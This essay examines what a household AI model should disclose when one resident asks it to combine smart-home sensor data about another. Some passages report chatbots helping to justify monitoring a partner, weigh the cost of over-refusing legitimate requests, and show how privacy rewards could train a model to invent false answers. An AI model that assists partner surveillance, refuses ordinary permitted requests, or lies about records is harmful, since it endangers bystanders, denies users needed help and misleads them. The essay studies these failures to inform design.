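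American courts have disagreed about whether people may secretly record their spouse's calls at home. In *Simpson v. Simpson* (1974), a federal appeals court excused a husband who had tapped the phone in the marital home. Other courts mostly declined to follow that decision, and the Eleventh Circuit, which had inherited it as precedent, overruled it in *Glazner v. Glazner* (2003). Parents have had more power to permit recording than spouses who merely share a home. In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a case about a 14-year-old's phone calls, another appeals court held that a parent may consent to recording on a child's behalf if the parent reasonably and in good faith believes it necessary for the child's best interests.

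### What the law leaves to the designer

The ICO's June 2026 guidance explains how UK data protection law applies to smart home products, including doorbells, speakers and home hubs. Lewis Silkin's *ICO guidance on the Internet of Things* (2026) calls it "the most granular statement yet" on the subject. The ICO's *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026) asks companies to set protective defaults and collect only what is strictly necessary.

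The guidance says that if one person in a home holds the main account and makes most of the decisions, the company should explain to additional account holders what each of them can control. The 2025 version of the ICO's *How should we tell people what we're doing?* went further, requiring companies to inform all potential users whose data they process, including people without an account. Another page from that version, *How do we ensure accountability in IoT products?*, acknowledged that people without an account may struggle to make choices or exercise their rights. But telling Sam how the doorbell works doesn't determine what the assistant should tell Alex about Sam.

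Two respondents to the ICO's consultation raised domestic violence. The regulator says in *Consultation on draft guidance on consumer Internet of Things products and services* that it has now acknowledged the problem in the guidance but saw no need for more detail. It also plans further guidance on AI agents. For now, a company can follow the rules on consent screens and privacy notices and still have no official answer to Wednesday's question.

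The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. If the data is about somebody else, the company needs a legal basis under the GDPR to hand it over. The right also doesn't cover information the company infers from the data. Alex might therefore be able to demand the lock's log, but could not use this right to demand a conclusion about who stayed the night. A designer who has the assistant decline to draw that conclusion would not be withholding anything the Data Act guarantees.

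The designer also has to decide what counts as evidence of permission. The assistant can verify that Alex is signed in and use faces and phones to guess who lives in the home, but it usually has only Alex's word that Sam agreed, or that the person in the next room is a child or a parent with dementia.

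## When to refuse, answer in part, ask or comply

When Alex asks about Tuesday night, the assistant has a few seconds to respond and little information beyond Alex's login, but its designer can choose a rule in advance. The rule could be to refuse every request to combine data about another person from different devices, to do whatever the account holder asks, or to decide by context.

### Three possible rules

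If the designer makes the assistant always refuse, nobody can persuade it to make an exception. It would still read out single records and explain the heating bill, but it would never combine data from several devices to answer a question about someone other than the requester. It wouldn't have to work out whether Alex is jealous or worried about burglars, and Alex would gain nothing by inventing a burglary. Sam would also know in advance what the assistant will never tell Alex.

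This rule stops the wrong requests. Most recorded abuse with household devices needs only one device, so a controlling partner would still get a doorbell camera alert about every visitor. But the assistant would refuse a woman who asks it to check the motion sensors and the kettle's smart plug to see whether her elderly mother is up. And Alex could still piece Tuesday together in half an hour by opening each app.

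The best argument for complying is that when people can already see the data, a refusal keeps nothing secret and only makes them combine it themselves. The assistant also knows less about the household than anyone living in it, so it can't easily judge which partners can be trusted with footage from their own front door. Complying also spares innocent people from having to explain themselves. Someone who fears that their father is drinking again, for example, shouldn't have to tell the assistant so. Manufacturers already tend to leave responsibility with the user. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), an analysis of major brands' privacy policies, found that the policies that mention bystanders usually do so in obscure disclaimers that try to make the device owner responsible, with almost no guidance on what the owner should do.

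But a login is poor evidence that someone should get an answer. *Coercive Control Resistant Design* (Burne James, Franklin and colleagues, 2019), a guide for IBM, points out that abusers are often authenticated users with ordinary privileges, so they fall outside the threats that security engineers normally plan for. The design of assistants makes this worse. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that assistants are still mostly organised around one person's information and authority, even when their work involves other people. The argument that the user could get the same information by hand is also much stronger for a list of door events than for a conclusion about Sam's evening, which no app contains.

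The same records can identify a burglar or help someone police a partner. An assistant that decides by context has to tell these uses apart, and there is reason to doubt how well language models can do that. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) reports a December 2025 test in which six chatbots each received 1,600 prompts asking for a message justifying some form of digital abuse, such as tracking someone who had objected. Four of the chatbots refused fewer than 1% of the prompts, while ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 97%. A further test used 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in how they described the victim. ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often, and Claude 10.8 times as often, when the victim was a partner instead of a stranger or acquaintance. About two thirds of Claude's lapses in the main test involved monitoring.

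These requests were for text, not sensor data, and newer models have replaced the two tested. The researchers also favoured pairs of a kind that had already produced lapses, so the multiples don't describe everyday use. In a household, the relationship should carry some weight, because partners can be entitled to know things about each other that strangers aren't. But here the word "wife" made the models more lenient about conduct that the prompt presented as unwelcome.

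The study also gives the contextual rule some support. When Lyu and colleagues added a preamble citing the EU's directive on violence against women, all six systems refused nearly everything, so they could recognise the problem once the prompt pointed it out. But the study included no legitimate requests, so it doesn't show how many of those the preamble would have blocked.

A contextual rule is therefore safer if the designer chooses the relevant features in advance than if the assistant forms an overall impression of a couple. Six features do most of the work:

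- covertness, or whether the subject knows that someone is asking
- duration, or how long a period the answer covers
- detail, or how much it reveals
- purpose
- power, or who depends on whom
- urgency, or what happens if the answer comes late

The rule should rely most on how long a period the request covers and how much detail it seeks. Alex can't easily disguise a request for a month of records or a guest's name, because the assistant has to provide that information. Alex can lie about the purpose or the urgency, and may describe the relationship misleadingly, so the rule should use those claims mainly to narrow the answer.

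### What refusals cost when abuse is rare

Suppose people make 100,000 requests to combine data about someone else, and 1% of these are abusive. If the assistant refuses 90% of the abusive requests and 5% of the rest, it refuses 900 abusive requests and 4,950 others. These numbers are invented, but they show that when abuse is rare, most of the requests a fairly accurate filter refuses can be ones that aren't abusive.

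| Rule | Abusive requests refused (of 1,000) | Legitimate requests refused (of 99,000) | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse selectively | 900 | 4,950 | about 15% |
| Always refuse | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Always comply | 0 | 0 | no refusals |

Whether 15% is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The selective assistant turns away 5.5 legitimate requests for each abusive one it stops. That is worth it if answering an abusive request does more than 5.5 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. It probably does, because the first mistake can endanger somebody and the second is usually an annoyance. Always refusing is worth it only if the harm ratio is above 99. It stops 100 more abusive requests than the selective assistant but turns away 94,050 more legitimate ones, or about 940 for each.

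These thresholds rise if refused abusers can open the apps and combine the data themselves. If only one in five gives up, the selective rule is justified only at a ratio of at least 27.5, and the flat rule only at 495 or more. Some wrongful refusals are also far worse than an annoyance, such as refusing to help someone find out whether their mother has collapsed. On these figures, a flat refusal is hard to defend unless abuse is much more common than 1%.

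Abusive requests might make up 5% of the total, in which case about 49% of the selective assistant's refusals would be correct. A small number of abusers could account for that share, because someone who checks on a partner every night makes many requests. If 1% of users are abusive and ask ten times as often as everyone else, they make about 9% of requests. However, it is optimistic to assume that the assistant would refuse 90% of abusive requests. The two stricter chatbots in the test by Lyu and colleagues did slightly better, but on prompts that spelled out the abuse, unlike Alex's question.

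With these invented figures, about 85% of refusals go to people who have done nothing wrong. A refusal therefore shouldn't sound like an accusation, and the assistant shouldn't report anyone because it refused their request. Burne James and colleagues count automatic reports to the police among the "controlling" responses to abuse, which take decisions away from victims and may cause the abuser to escalate.

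### Between refusing and complying

The cost of a wrong guess falls if the assistant has something to offer other than yes or no.

| Response | What Alex might be told | Cost to an innocent requester | Danger for a subject at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrower answer | The front door is locked | May not learn what they needed | The requester can recover the rest by asking more questions |
| Asking the purpose | The answer depends on what it's for | Has to explain something private | The requester can lie |
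| Requiring the subject's agreement | Sam has to agree first | Has to wait, and gets nothing if the subject can't reply | Sam may agree out of fear, or suffer for saying no |
| Making the query visible | Sam will be able to see this question | Reveals their own worries to the subject | Notice can start a confrontation |

People prefer a partial answer to a flat refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants each rated eight chatbot responses, imagining a harmless motive for half of the questions and a malicious one for the other half. The responses included bare refusals, refusals with a reason or an alternative, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance, which gave general information without usable specifics, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a bare refusal, and the imagined motive made almost no difference.

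A home assistant shouldn't copy this directly, for two reasons. Participants liked full compliance best even when they imagined a malicious motive, so ratings from people in Alex's position aren't enough to decide how much to reveal about Sam. The study's partial answers were also deliberately vague, with no mention that anything was missing. If a home assistant told Alex only that Tuesday had been "a normal evening", Alex might reasonably conclude that nobody came. The assistant would be more honest if it answered a smaller question exactly and said what the answer left out.

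Vague answers also fail under questioning. In *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote messages for users who wanted to keep something private, while a simulated recipient asked ordinary follow-up questions. Another model then tried to guess the secret. After two rounds of questions, the share of exact guesses had risen by 11.8 percentage points for vague messages, 8.3 for messages that left the secret out and 6.2 for messages that hid nothing. The rise was largest for vague messages, apparently because an evasive reply invites more questions. Between intimates, being vague about facts that could lead to discrimination, such as an illness, scored no better overall than not hiding them, because a partner already knows too much for a phrase like "a health matter" to conceal anything.

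In that experiment, the most robust strategy was to replace the secret with a plausible falsehood. Xiao and colleagues restrict this to facts about the user, although in their example the user tells a partner that a colleague's disciplinary case involved somebody else. A home assistant shouldn't do this at all. If it invented a harmless guest for Tuesday, it would be lying to Alex about who had been in Alex's home, and Alex might confront the wrong person.

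Asking why a user wants the information is more useful for limiting the answer than for deciding whether to give one. If Alex mentions a missing laptop, the assistant can limit its check to whether anyone came in while the house was empty. If Alex made up the missing laptop, the answer still reveals very little about Sam. But the question also burdens honest people, some of whom would rather not discuss a family illness or a suspected theft with a machine whose history others can read.

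Requiring agreement from the person the data is about suits requests that can wait, between people who are free to say no. If Alex asks for combined data about Sam, the assistant could ask Sam privately, and tell Alex the same thing whether Sam has declined or hasn't replied. This protects Sam only if Alex is used to waiting, because when Alex expects an immediate yes, a delay is as dangerous for Sam as a refusal.

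Showing people which questions others have asked about them deters those who would be ashamed to be caught asking. Owners may be more open to this than one would expect. In the 2024 household survey by He and colleagues, over 40% of the participants who had been uneasy about letting a spouse, roommate or in-home carer see or hear recordings changed their minds if that person was in the recording. Letting people see questions about themselves seems only slightly different from letting them see recordings of themselves.

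But people can also use a log of questions against each other. The review by Chen and colleagues describes people who shared a chatbot account and used its visible history to check whether the others were following the rules. Private questions about a disagreement were later used to confront the person who had asked them. If Sam and Alex can read each other's questions, Sam may stop asking for help.

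A notice could provoke violence. Sam might see that Alex has been checking and confront Alex. Alex might discover that the assistant told Sam and retaliate against Sam. Worst of all, the requester may be a victim, and the notice would then go to the abuser. The IBM guide quotes a warning that a device visibly going offline can trigger worse violence, and an unexpected notification could do the same. In one of the guide's fictional examples, a shopping app notifies everyone on a shared account that a man has bought clothes, and his abusive partner restricts his money for a week. Burne James and colleagues suggest that the app should have warned him before he paid.

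An assistant could likewise tell requesters, before it looks anything up, that the subject will be able to see the question. Someone checking on a partner in secret may then drop the question, and a victim can withdraw it safely. The assistant should also keep the record of the question somewhere Sam can look it up, instead of sending an alert to Sam's phone while Alex is sitting next to it. These measures are largely untested. Of the 118 risks that Chen and colleagues collected from the studies, only 32 came with a response that somebody had built or tried, and many of the ideas for protecting bystanders, such as opt-outs and real-time consent, are still proposals.

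### When a refusal gives the answer away

Suppose the assistant reads the records before deciding whether to answer. If Sam was alone all evening, it tells Alex that nobody came, but if it finds a visitor, it declines to answer because it considers that Sam's business. Alex will soon work out that a refusal means Sam had a visitor.

Database researchers ran into this problem long ago, when they wanted systems that would answer statistical questions about confidential records but refuse any question whose answer would expose an individual entry. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database contains three secret numbers. Someone asks for their sum and learns that it is 15, then asks for the largest, and the system refuses because the answer would reveal a secret. If the largest were 9, the system could safely answer, because the person wouldn't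 know which of the three it was. The answer would reveal a secret only if the largest were 5, since all three would then have to be 5 to add up to 15. The person can therefore work out every number in the database from the refusal.

To solve this, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed in *Simulatable auditing* that somebody who knows only the questions so far and the answers already given should be able to predict whether the system will refuse the next question. A refusal then contains no new information. In the example, the system would have to refuse to name the largest number whenever it had already given the sum, even if the largest was 9.

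A home assistant must therefore base its decision on the request, not the data. If it won't tell Alex who visited Sam, it must also decline on evenings when nobody did. This can hurt both of them. On most evenings "nobody came" would be true and might have reassured Alex, and Sam is worse off if Alex keeps suspecting a visit that never happened.

A looser policy still reveals information. Suppose Sam has a guest on one evening in five, and the assistant refuses to answer on 90% of those evenings and 10% of the others. A refusal should then raise Alex's estimate of the chance of a guest from 20% to 69%. That makes it stronger evidence than the late-night music or the movement in the living room.

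The wording of an answer can leak information in the same way. If the assistant gives a narrower answer only when it has found something, the narrower answer reveals that it found something. A progress message saying that it is reviewing the hallway camera also leaks information if it appears only on some evenings. If Sam could hide individual evenings, Alex would notice which ones were missing, so an opt-out should apply to all of them. The simplest safeguard is for the assistant to decide what it will answer before it opens any records, and then fetch only what that answer needs.

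The principle allows the assistant to consider the conversation so far. If Alex tries to piece together Tuesday's events one question at a time, the assistant may answer the questions about the doorbell and the living room, then decline the one about the front door because answering it would complete the timeline, provided it would have declined regardless of what the lock had recorded. It can also raise the alarm if it notices a fire or someone lying on the floor. Alex can then infer from its silence at other times only that it has noticed no such emergency.

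### Seven requests

The assistant should answer Alex's question about Tuesday only in part, mainly because it asks for a visitor's name and length of stay and Sam doesn't know Alex is asking. The question also isn't urgent. The assistant can show Alex the doorbell clip, which Alex could quickly find without help, and report whether anyone came in while the house was empty. It should then explain that it doesn't work out who visits other people in the home or how long they stay, and suggest asking Sam.

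The survey by He and colleagues offers some indirect support for answering only about times when the house was empty. Of those who were uneasy about sharing data with a spouse, 30% became comfortable if the spouse could look only when nobody was at home. The researchers suspect that people don't want their spouses to spy on them. If Alex really has lost a laptop and the house was never empty, Sam was there and is the best person to ask, so the limit delays an innocent Alex by only a few minutes. If Alex asks the same question every night, the assistant should treat the questions together as a request for a month of records.

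After a break-in, urgency and purpose favor combining data. If Alex comes home on Friday to a smashed window, the assistant should combine everything it has from the hours when the house was empty, including faces, and offer to save the footage for the police. It doesn't need the burglar's consent. The survey participants were more willing to share data in an emergency and wanted to limit access by when the data was recorded, which is how the assistant should limit this answer. Alex could invent a break-in to find out about Sam, but would get only data from the hours when Sam was out. Sam lives there too, so Sam should be able to get the same answer without an account.

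In the most urgent case, a woman asks at nine in the morning whether her mother, who has dementia and lives alone, has got up. The motion sensors have registered nothing since ten the night before. The mother could die while the assistant waits for her agreement, and saying only that the front door is locked could falsely reassure the daughter. The assistant should say where and when it last detected movement and whether the sensors are still working, because a sensor with a dead battery also registers nothing. It should then suggest phoning the mother or sending a neighbour round. This answer combines data from several devices but reveals little about the mother's life. If the daughter instead asked how often her brother had visited since the summer, the assistant should decline, because the request would cover months of data, serve a family dispute and have no urgency.

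What the assistant should tell a parent about a teenager who is out late depends on when the parent asks. If a parent asks on Sunday morning when their 16-year-old got in, the assistant should answer from the lock's record alone. If it is three in the morning and he still isn't back, it should also give his phone's last location and anything the doorbell camera recorded when he left. Once he is home, it shouldn't reconstruct his whole evening because a parent is curious about his friends. Parents have authority here, though it shrinks as he grows up, and his best protection is probably to know beforehand what they can ask. According to Chen and colleagues' review, parents who could see their children's chatbot histories inspected them and screened what the children typed, which left the children less control over their own use.

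An employer might ask the assistant for an account of a nanny's working day. How much the assistant should share depends on the purpose of the request and the employer's power over the nanny. A parent can fairly ask whether the baby napped or got home from the park, and the assistant can combine data from several devices to answer. It should leave out how long the nanny sat down or how quickly she responded when the baby cried. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), a long-term study of smart homes, recommends restricting the use of sensor data to evaluate people. The nanny should be able to see what her employer has asked, which is a better option here than in a violent relationship. She should also be able to dispute the answer, since a camera may not show that she was in the next room preparing a bottle. If the child has been hurt, the assistant should provide all the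 data from around the time of the accident.

A victim compiling evidence against her partner is the hardest case for any rule. She wants weeks of detailed records about him without his knowledge, which makes her request worse than Alex's in duration, detail and covertness. The two requests differ in purpose and in who holds power, but those are the features the assistant is least able to verify. Refusing would abandon her, and notifying her partner could get her hurt.

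One way the assistant could help her is to report what someone did with the devices but not where that person was. A log of who changed the thermostat, unlocked the door remotely or opened the live video would document much of the harassment without tracing anyone's movements. The assistant could give that log to anyone who lives in the home. An abuser who asked for it would mostly learn about changes to the heating, but some risk remains because it would also show him if his partner had been checking the cameras. The log won't always be enough for her, because some devices don't record who used them and she may need to match the changes to her partner's movements. In that case, the assistant can help her save the raw records and suggest that she take them to an advocate.

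Even that advice needs care, because an abuser who can get into her accounts could find a list of helplines in her chat history. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) cites an expert review of four models, two of them built to address intimate partner violence, in which 60% of the answers about technology-facilitated abuse lacked critical safety warnings.

The last request is for an alert whenever a partner leaves the house. It needs only the doorbell camera and discloses one small fact at a time, so a rule against combining data across devices would allow it, but it is one of the most dangerous requests here. The IBM guide describes doorbell notifications that trap victims by telling the abuser when they try to leave, and warns that violence most often escalates when a victim leaves. The deciding factors are duration and power, because the alert has no end and works best on someone who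 isn't free to go.

Refusing barely inconveniences an innocent couple, since they can text each other. The assistant could offer an alert for a door left open or an empty house, neither of which tracks a particular person. Some people do need alerts about a particular person, such as someone whose husband has dementia and wanders at night, but an alert limited to the front door between midnight and six would be enough for that. If two healthy adults both want alerts about each other, the assistant could set them up from each person's own phone and have them expire after a week unless both renew. A partner who changes their mind could then let the alerts lapse, although an abuser would still notice and might demand that they be renewed.

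## Training a model to follow the rule

Once a designer has decided what the assistant should tell Alex, a model still has to be trained to give that answer. Developers usually write a description of the behaviour they want, turn it into examples, and train the model on those examples.

### What developers have written down

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has a rule about private individuals that requires the model to decline "requests for private or sensitive information about people", even if the information is available online. The rule has "root" status, so neither users nor companies that build on the model can override it. Whether something counts as private depends partly on context.

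The examples under the rule are about strangers. The model should give out a mayor's office number but not her personal one, and should help someone approach a company's staff without listing their home addresses. None of the examples involves a home or its sensors, and it isn't obvious how the rule would work there. A strict reading would stop a parent from asking when a child got in, while a loose one might allow nearly anything between people who live together. OpenAI's guidance for live video concerns danger. For example, the model should warn the user if a pan on the stove starts giving off black smoke.

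OpenAI's rule on illicit behaviour in the same version forbids the model from asking about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. A home assistant could still ask Alex about the missing laptop to decide how much to include in its answer.

OpenAI replaced this text on 29 October 2026 with a version organised around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This gives the model a reason to consider Sam. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes a new section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools, which would include a home's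 device records.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions "philosophically and practically similar". Alex's question is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in such cases.

Anthropic has a comparable document, a constitution for its Claude models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the January 2026 version moved from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles but kept a few absolute bans, such as the one on helping with biological weapons. A question about a partner's guest falls well outside such bans, so the model would have to weigh the interests itself. Google's and Amazon's sample questions indicate which requests those companies want their home assistants to answer.

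OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. No training process covers every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI also argues that specific rules help when a model lacks information about a user's full situation. That is a good reason for an explicit rule about household members, because a model has very little information about Alex and Sam's relationship.

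### Building the examples

The designer can generate training scenarios from the five parameters of contextual integrity. The sender is nearly always the assistant, so the variety has to come from the other four. Six relationships between requester and subject, five kinds of information, four lengths of time and four conditions (such as an emergency or the subject's consent) make 480 combinations. A language model can turn each one into a short story with invented device logs, and the designer can discard the absurd ones.

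Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, used a similar process for agents that do tasks such as searching a user's files and then writing an email. Three language models generated people, stories and instructions. For each scenario, they listed the facts that the task required and the sensitive facts that it didn't, then added realistic clutter such as email signatures and calendar invitations. An agent with no special privacy instructions attempted each task, and the researchers kept only the scenarios in which it leaked something. They also capped the number of scenarios on any one subject, because all three models wrote about health too often. A model asked for household scenarios would probably overuse some subjects too, such as jealous husbands.

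Next, 599 people recruited online compared two answers to each scenario. They marked whether each answer leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, chose the better answer, and explained why. This produced 3,516 sets of judgements on 1,350 scenarios. Two annotators agreed about 78% of the time on whether an answer leaked sensitive information.

Those annotators read the stories as outsiders. In a home, their judgments would depend on whose position they imagined themselves in, since people in the owner's role approve of more sharing than people in the bystander's role. A designer could recruit some people to judge as account holders and others as partners without an account, teenagers, cleaners and guests, and store their labels separately. If owners approve of an answer and bystanders reject it, averaging their labels gives a middling score that reflects neither group's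 view. It makes more sense to treat the disagreement as a sign that a partial answer is right.

Some scenarios also need labels from people who work with abuse victims. An ordinary annotator would see nothing wrong with telling a man when his partner will be at the grocery store.

### What to reward

The designer can first train the model to imitate good answers, using labelled examples. The next stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same request, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The result depends heavily on what the scoring system measures.

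CI-RL, which Lan and colleagues published in 2025, checks answers by text matching. Each scenario lists values that an answer must contain and values that it must not. As Tamber and colleagues describe it, a language model generated the scenarios and their lists, so no person decided what was private. For Alex's question, an answer might have to include the time of the doorbell clip and leave out the guest's name. Text matching would catch the name but miss a description such as "Sam's friend from the climbing gym".

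Tamber and colleagues use a second language model as a judge instead. Before it scores new answers to a scenario, they give it the annotators' comments on the two original answers. The judge then compares the new answers in pairs, in both orders, because such judges can favour whichever answer they see first. The researchers also deduct points from any answer less than half as long as the originals, because a model could otherwise avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

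As an alternative, they trained a separate reward model on the annotators' preferences and leak labels. The table shows how the three methods changed Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model, on 200 test scenarios.

| Training method | Leaked something sensitive | Omitted something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| CI-RL's text matching | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
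| Separate reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge that reads the annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The judge with annotations also did best on the combined measure for the two other small models the researchers trained. They trained the separate reward model only on leaks and preferences because they considered the marked omissions too few to learn from. Annotators had marked omissions on only about 17% of the answers in the training data, compared with 58% for leaks. The model trained with this reward model leaked half as often as before but left out more of what people needed. A home assistant trained that way would protect Sam partly by failing to tell a parent that the children were home.

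The test somewhat favours the judge, because the scenarios came from the same process as its training data, while CI-RL used its own data. The models trained with the judge also improved on two benchmarks from other researchers, but two thirds of the best version's answers still leaked or omitted something. Larger models perform much better before this training.

Another difficulty is that these agents were mostly deciding what to tell somebody other than the user. At home, the recipient is often the user, so the assistant has to withhold information from the person it is working for, even though developers otherwise train models to do what that person asks. A model that has learned to be discreet in emails may not be discreet with Alex.

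### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose answering a legitimate request earns 1 point, answering an abusive one loses *k* points, and refusing earns nothing. If *p* is the chance that the request is legitimate, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*).

With *k* = 9, the assistant should comply only when it is more than 90% sure that the request is legitimate, and with *k* = 99, only when it is more than 99% sure. If 13% of the people who phrase a question the way Alex did are trying to control someone, then at *k* = 9 the assistant should refuse everyone who phrases it that way, including the 87% who are not. A high *k* can therefore produce over-refusal even when the assistant follows the reward perfectly.

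The formula gives no penalty for refusing, although a refusal can harm the daughter whose mother hasn't got up. If the assistant loses *r* points for refusing a legitimate request, the threshold for complying falls to *k*/(1 + *k* + *r*). With *k* = 9 and *r* = 8, the assistant should comply whenever the request is more likely legitimate than not.

Allowing partial answers changes the calculation again. If *k* is again 9, with no penalty for refusing, and a partial answer earns 0.6 points with a legitimate requester but loses only 1 point with an abusive one, the assistant should refuse when *p* is below 62.5%, answer in part up to about 95%, and answer in full above that. Many requests it would have refused now get a useful partial answer, as do some it would have answered in full. The model has no reason to learn to give partial answers if its designer scores only full answers and refusals.

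In practice, nobody may ever write *k* down. It depends on the annotators' instructions, the penalty for short answers and, less obviously, the mix of training examples. If half of the training requests are abusive but only 1% of real ones are, the odds of abuse in training are 99 times the real odds, so a model trained at *k* = 9 may behave as though *k* were 891. Tamber and colleagues' selection of scenarios has a similar effect, because they kept only scenarios containing something the agent should have withheld. A training set for homes therefore needs many ordinary requests, such as ones about heating bills and dog walkers.

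The company that trains the model makes most of these choices, and a vendor that builds a home product on the model can adjust its behaviour with instructions. Alex can influence both companies by complaining or cancelling the subscription. Sam isn't a customer, and if the assistant's answer leads to a month of questioning, the vendor will probably never hear about it. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to set *k* too low, at least until a case reaches the news.

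A single penalty *k* is also too crude. Naming one visitor at the front door and sending an alert whenever a partner leaves can do very different amounts of harm, so the scoring system should base the penalty on what the answer reveals.

### Rewards that favour lying

Xiao and colleagues found that a plausible falsehood held up best under follow-up questions. Messages with a false detail in place of the secret also kept 98.5% of the usefulness of unprotected messages, while those that left the secret out kept 86.6%.

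The overall score multiplies usefulness by how well the message protected the secret. Averaged over seven models, substitution scored 0.76, omission 0.73, no protection 0.69 and generalisation (vaguer wording) 0.66.

Using that score as the reward for a home assistant would train it to invent a harmless guest for Tuesday. The reward therefore needs a separate penalty for false statements, large enough that no gain in privacy or usefulness can outweigh it. To apply the penalty, the scoring system has to compare each answer with the device records, since an invented guest looks convincing to anyone who reads only the answer.

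The scoring system should also give an exact partial answer full marks for accuracy, even though it contains less.

### Learning what one household wants

Because households differ, an assistant could learn each one's preferences. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called ARIEL that infers a user's wishes from their past decisions. If a user has let a bank have their full Social Security number to open an account, ARIEL concludes that they would also let the bank have part of it for the same purpose. When no earlier decision settles a request, ARIEL asks the user.

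The researchers tested ARIEL on decisions about education and smart-home data, comparing it with a language model that was simply shown the user's past decisions. ARIEL reduced the error in recognising requests the user would approve by up to 40.6%, on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken approvals. It remained effective with as few as 20 past decisions.

However, Flemings and colleagues define the data subject as the user. In Alex's home, a system like this would use Alex's past decisions, even though many of the records would be about Sam. If Alex keeps opening clips of Sam's visitors, the system could learn that "the household" is comfortable with it. Sam would have expressed no preference, and the assistant would have no sign that Sam's preference was missing.

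Agreeing to share a whole Social Security number, as in the example, covers sharing part of it, but agreeing to share two records separately doesn't cover combining them.

Rules that a user writes directly have the same weakness. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "Custom Rules" that users can set for dots, the company's always-on agents. If one person writes the rules for a home, those rules express that person's wishes about everyone else.

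A household system should store each person's preferences separately and apply those of the person the data is about. When ARIEL would ask the user, a home assistant should ask Sam, with the precautions that a violent relationship requires. If it has learned nothing from Sam, it should use a cautious default rather than Alex's habits. It would need that default for guests anyway, since most will never tell it anything. For this to work, Sam needs a way to give the assistant instructions that Alex can't edit.

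### Limits outside the model

Some researchers doubt that a language model should make these decisions at all. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) put a simple program, which they call a gate, between the model and the stored records. The gate checks the requester's role, the requester's relationship to the subject, and a label on each record, then passes on only what a written policy allows. It never reads the request, so Alex can't change its decision by giving a more convincing reason.

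The researchers tested the gate on 2,520 combinations of requester and record from an invented medical clinic, and it followed the policy every time. This mainly confirms that they built it correctly. Writing the labels is harder, so they tried having language models do it, using six models in seven configurations.

The models judged a record's sensitivity fairly well, matching the human label on 78% to 86% of records. They were much less reliable at identifying who should have access. The worst configuration reproduced the human list of permitted roles on only 23% of records, and the best on 80%. With the models' labels, the gate wrongly released between 9 and 64 records and wrongly blocked between 26 and 100. When each model labeled the same records five times, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed.

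Some of those errors may be ordinary disagreement, because the comparison relied on very few human labellers, but that can't explain the inconsistency. Thornton and colleagues argue that the content of a record doesn't determine who ought to see it. This is true in a home, where a motion reading doesn't show whether Alex may use it to learn about Sam's guest.

A gate would work well for data that clearly belongs to one person. If Sam's phone location carries a label that lets only Sam release it, the assistant can't reveal it to Alex, even if Alex makes up an emergency or the assistant looks it up without being asked. The gate is much less useful for records that Alex and Sam may both open.

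| Failure | Can training prevent it? | Can a gate prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alex invents a reason to get Sam's location | Sometimes | Yes, if only Sam may release it |
| The agent checks Sam's phone when Alex asked about the back door | Sometimes | Yes, if only Sam may release it |
| The assistant merges records that Alex may open into a timeline | Yes, if it has learned to decline | No |
| Alex builds the timeline through three separate questions | Sometimes, if it considers the whole conversation | No, because it ignores earlier requests |
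| The assistant names the wrong guest | Partly | No |
| Alex connects another company's model | No | Yes, if that model must also go through the gate |

The last row matters more now that Google lets outside agents access the homes on its platform. Google can train Gemini to decline Alex's question, but that training doesn't affect another company's model or an open model that Alex runs on a laptop. A limit enforced at the connection applies to all of these models.

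A vendor could also extend the gate to merged records by withholding the raw logs. The model could call a small program that answers one fixed question with yes or no, such as whether anyone came in while the house was empty. The model couldn't build a timeline from that answer alone, however Alex phrased the request. But somebody has to anticipate each useful question, and people ask things about their homes that no vendor would think of.

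Another approach is to remove sensitive details before the model sees them. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes a filter for assistants that watch a shared computer screen, with separate controls over what the assistant may observe, retain and say. On 480 invented screens, the filter removed 92% of the passwords, keys and personal details that text-recognition software could read. It removed an even larger share on types of screen it hadn't been designed around, but on those screens it kept only about 76% of the words needed for the task.

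A similar filter could remove names and faces from a home's camera descriptions, but it couldn't recognise "left after eleven" as sensitive, because the phrase is harmless in most homes on most nights. The control over what an assistant retains would still be useful. If the assistant identifies a guest while helping after a break-in, it shouldn't mention that guest when Alex asks about something else a month later.

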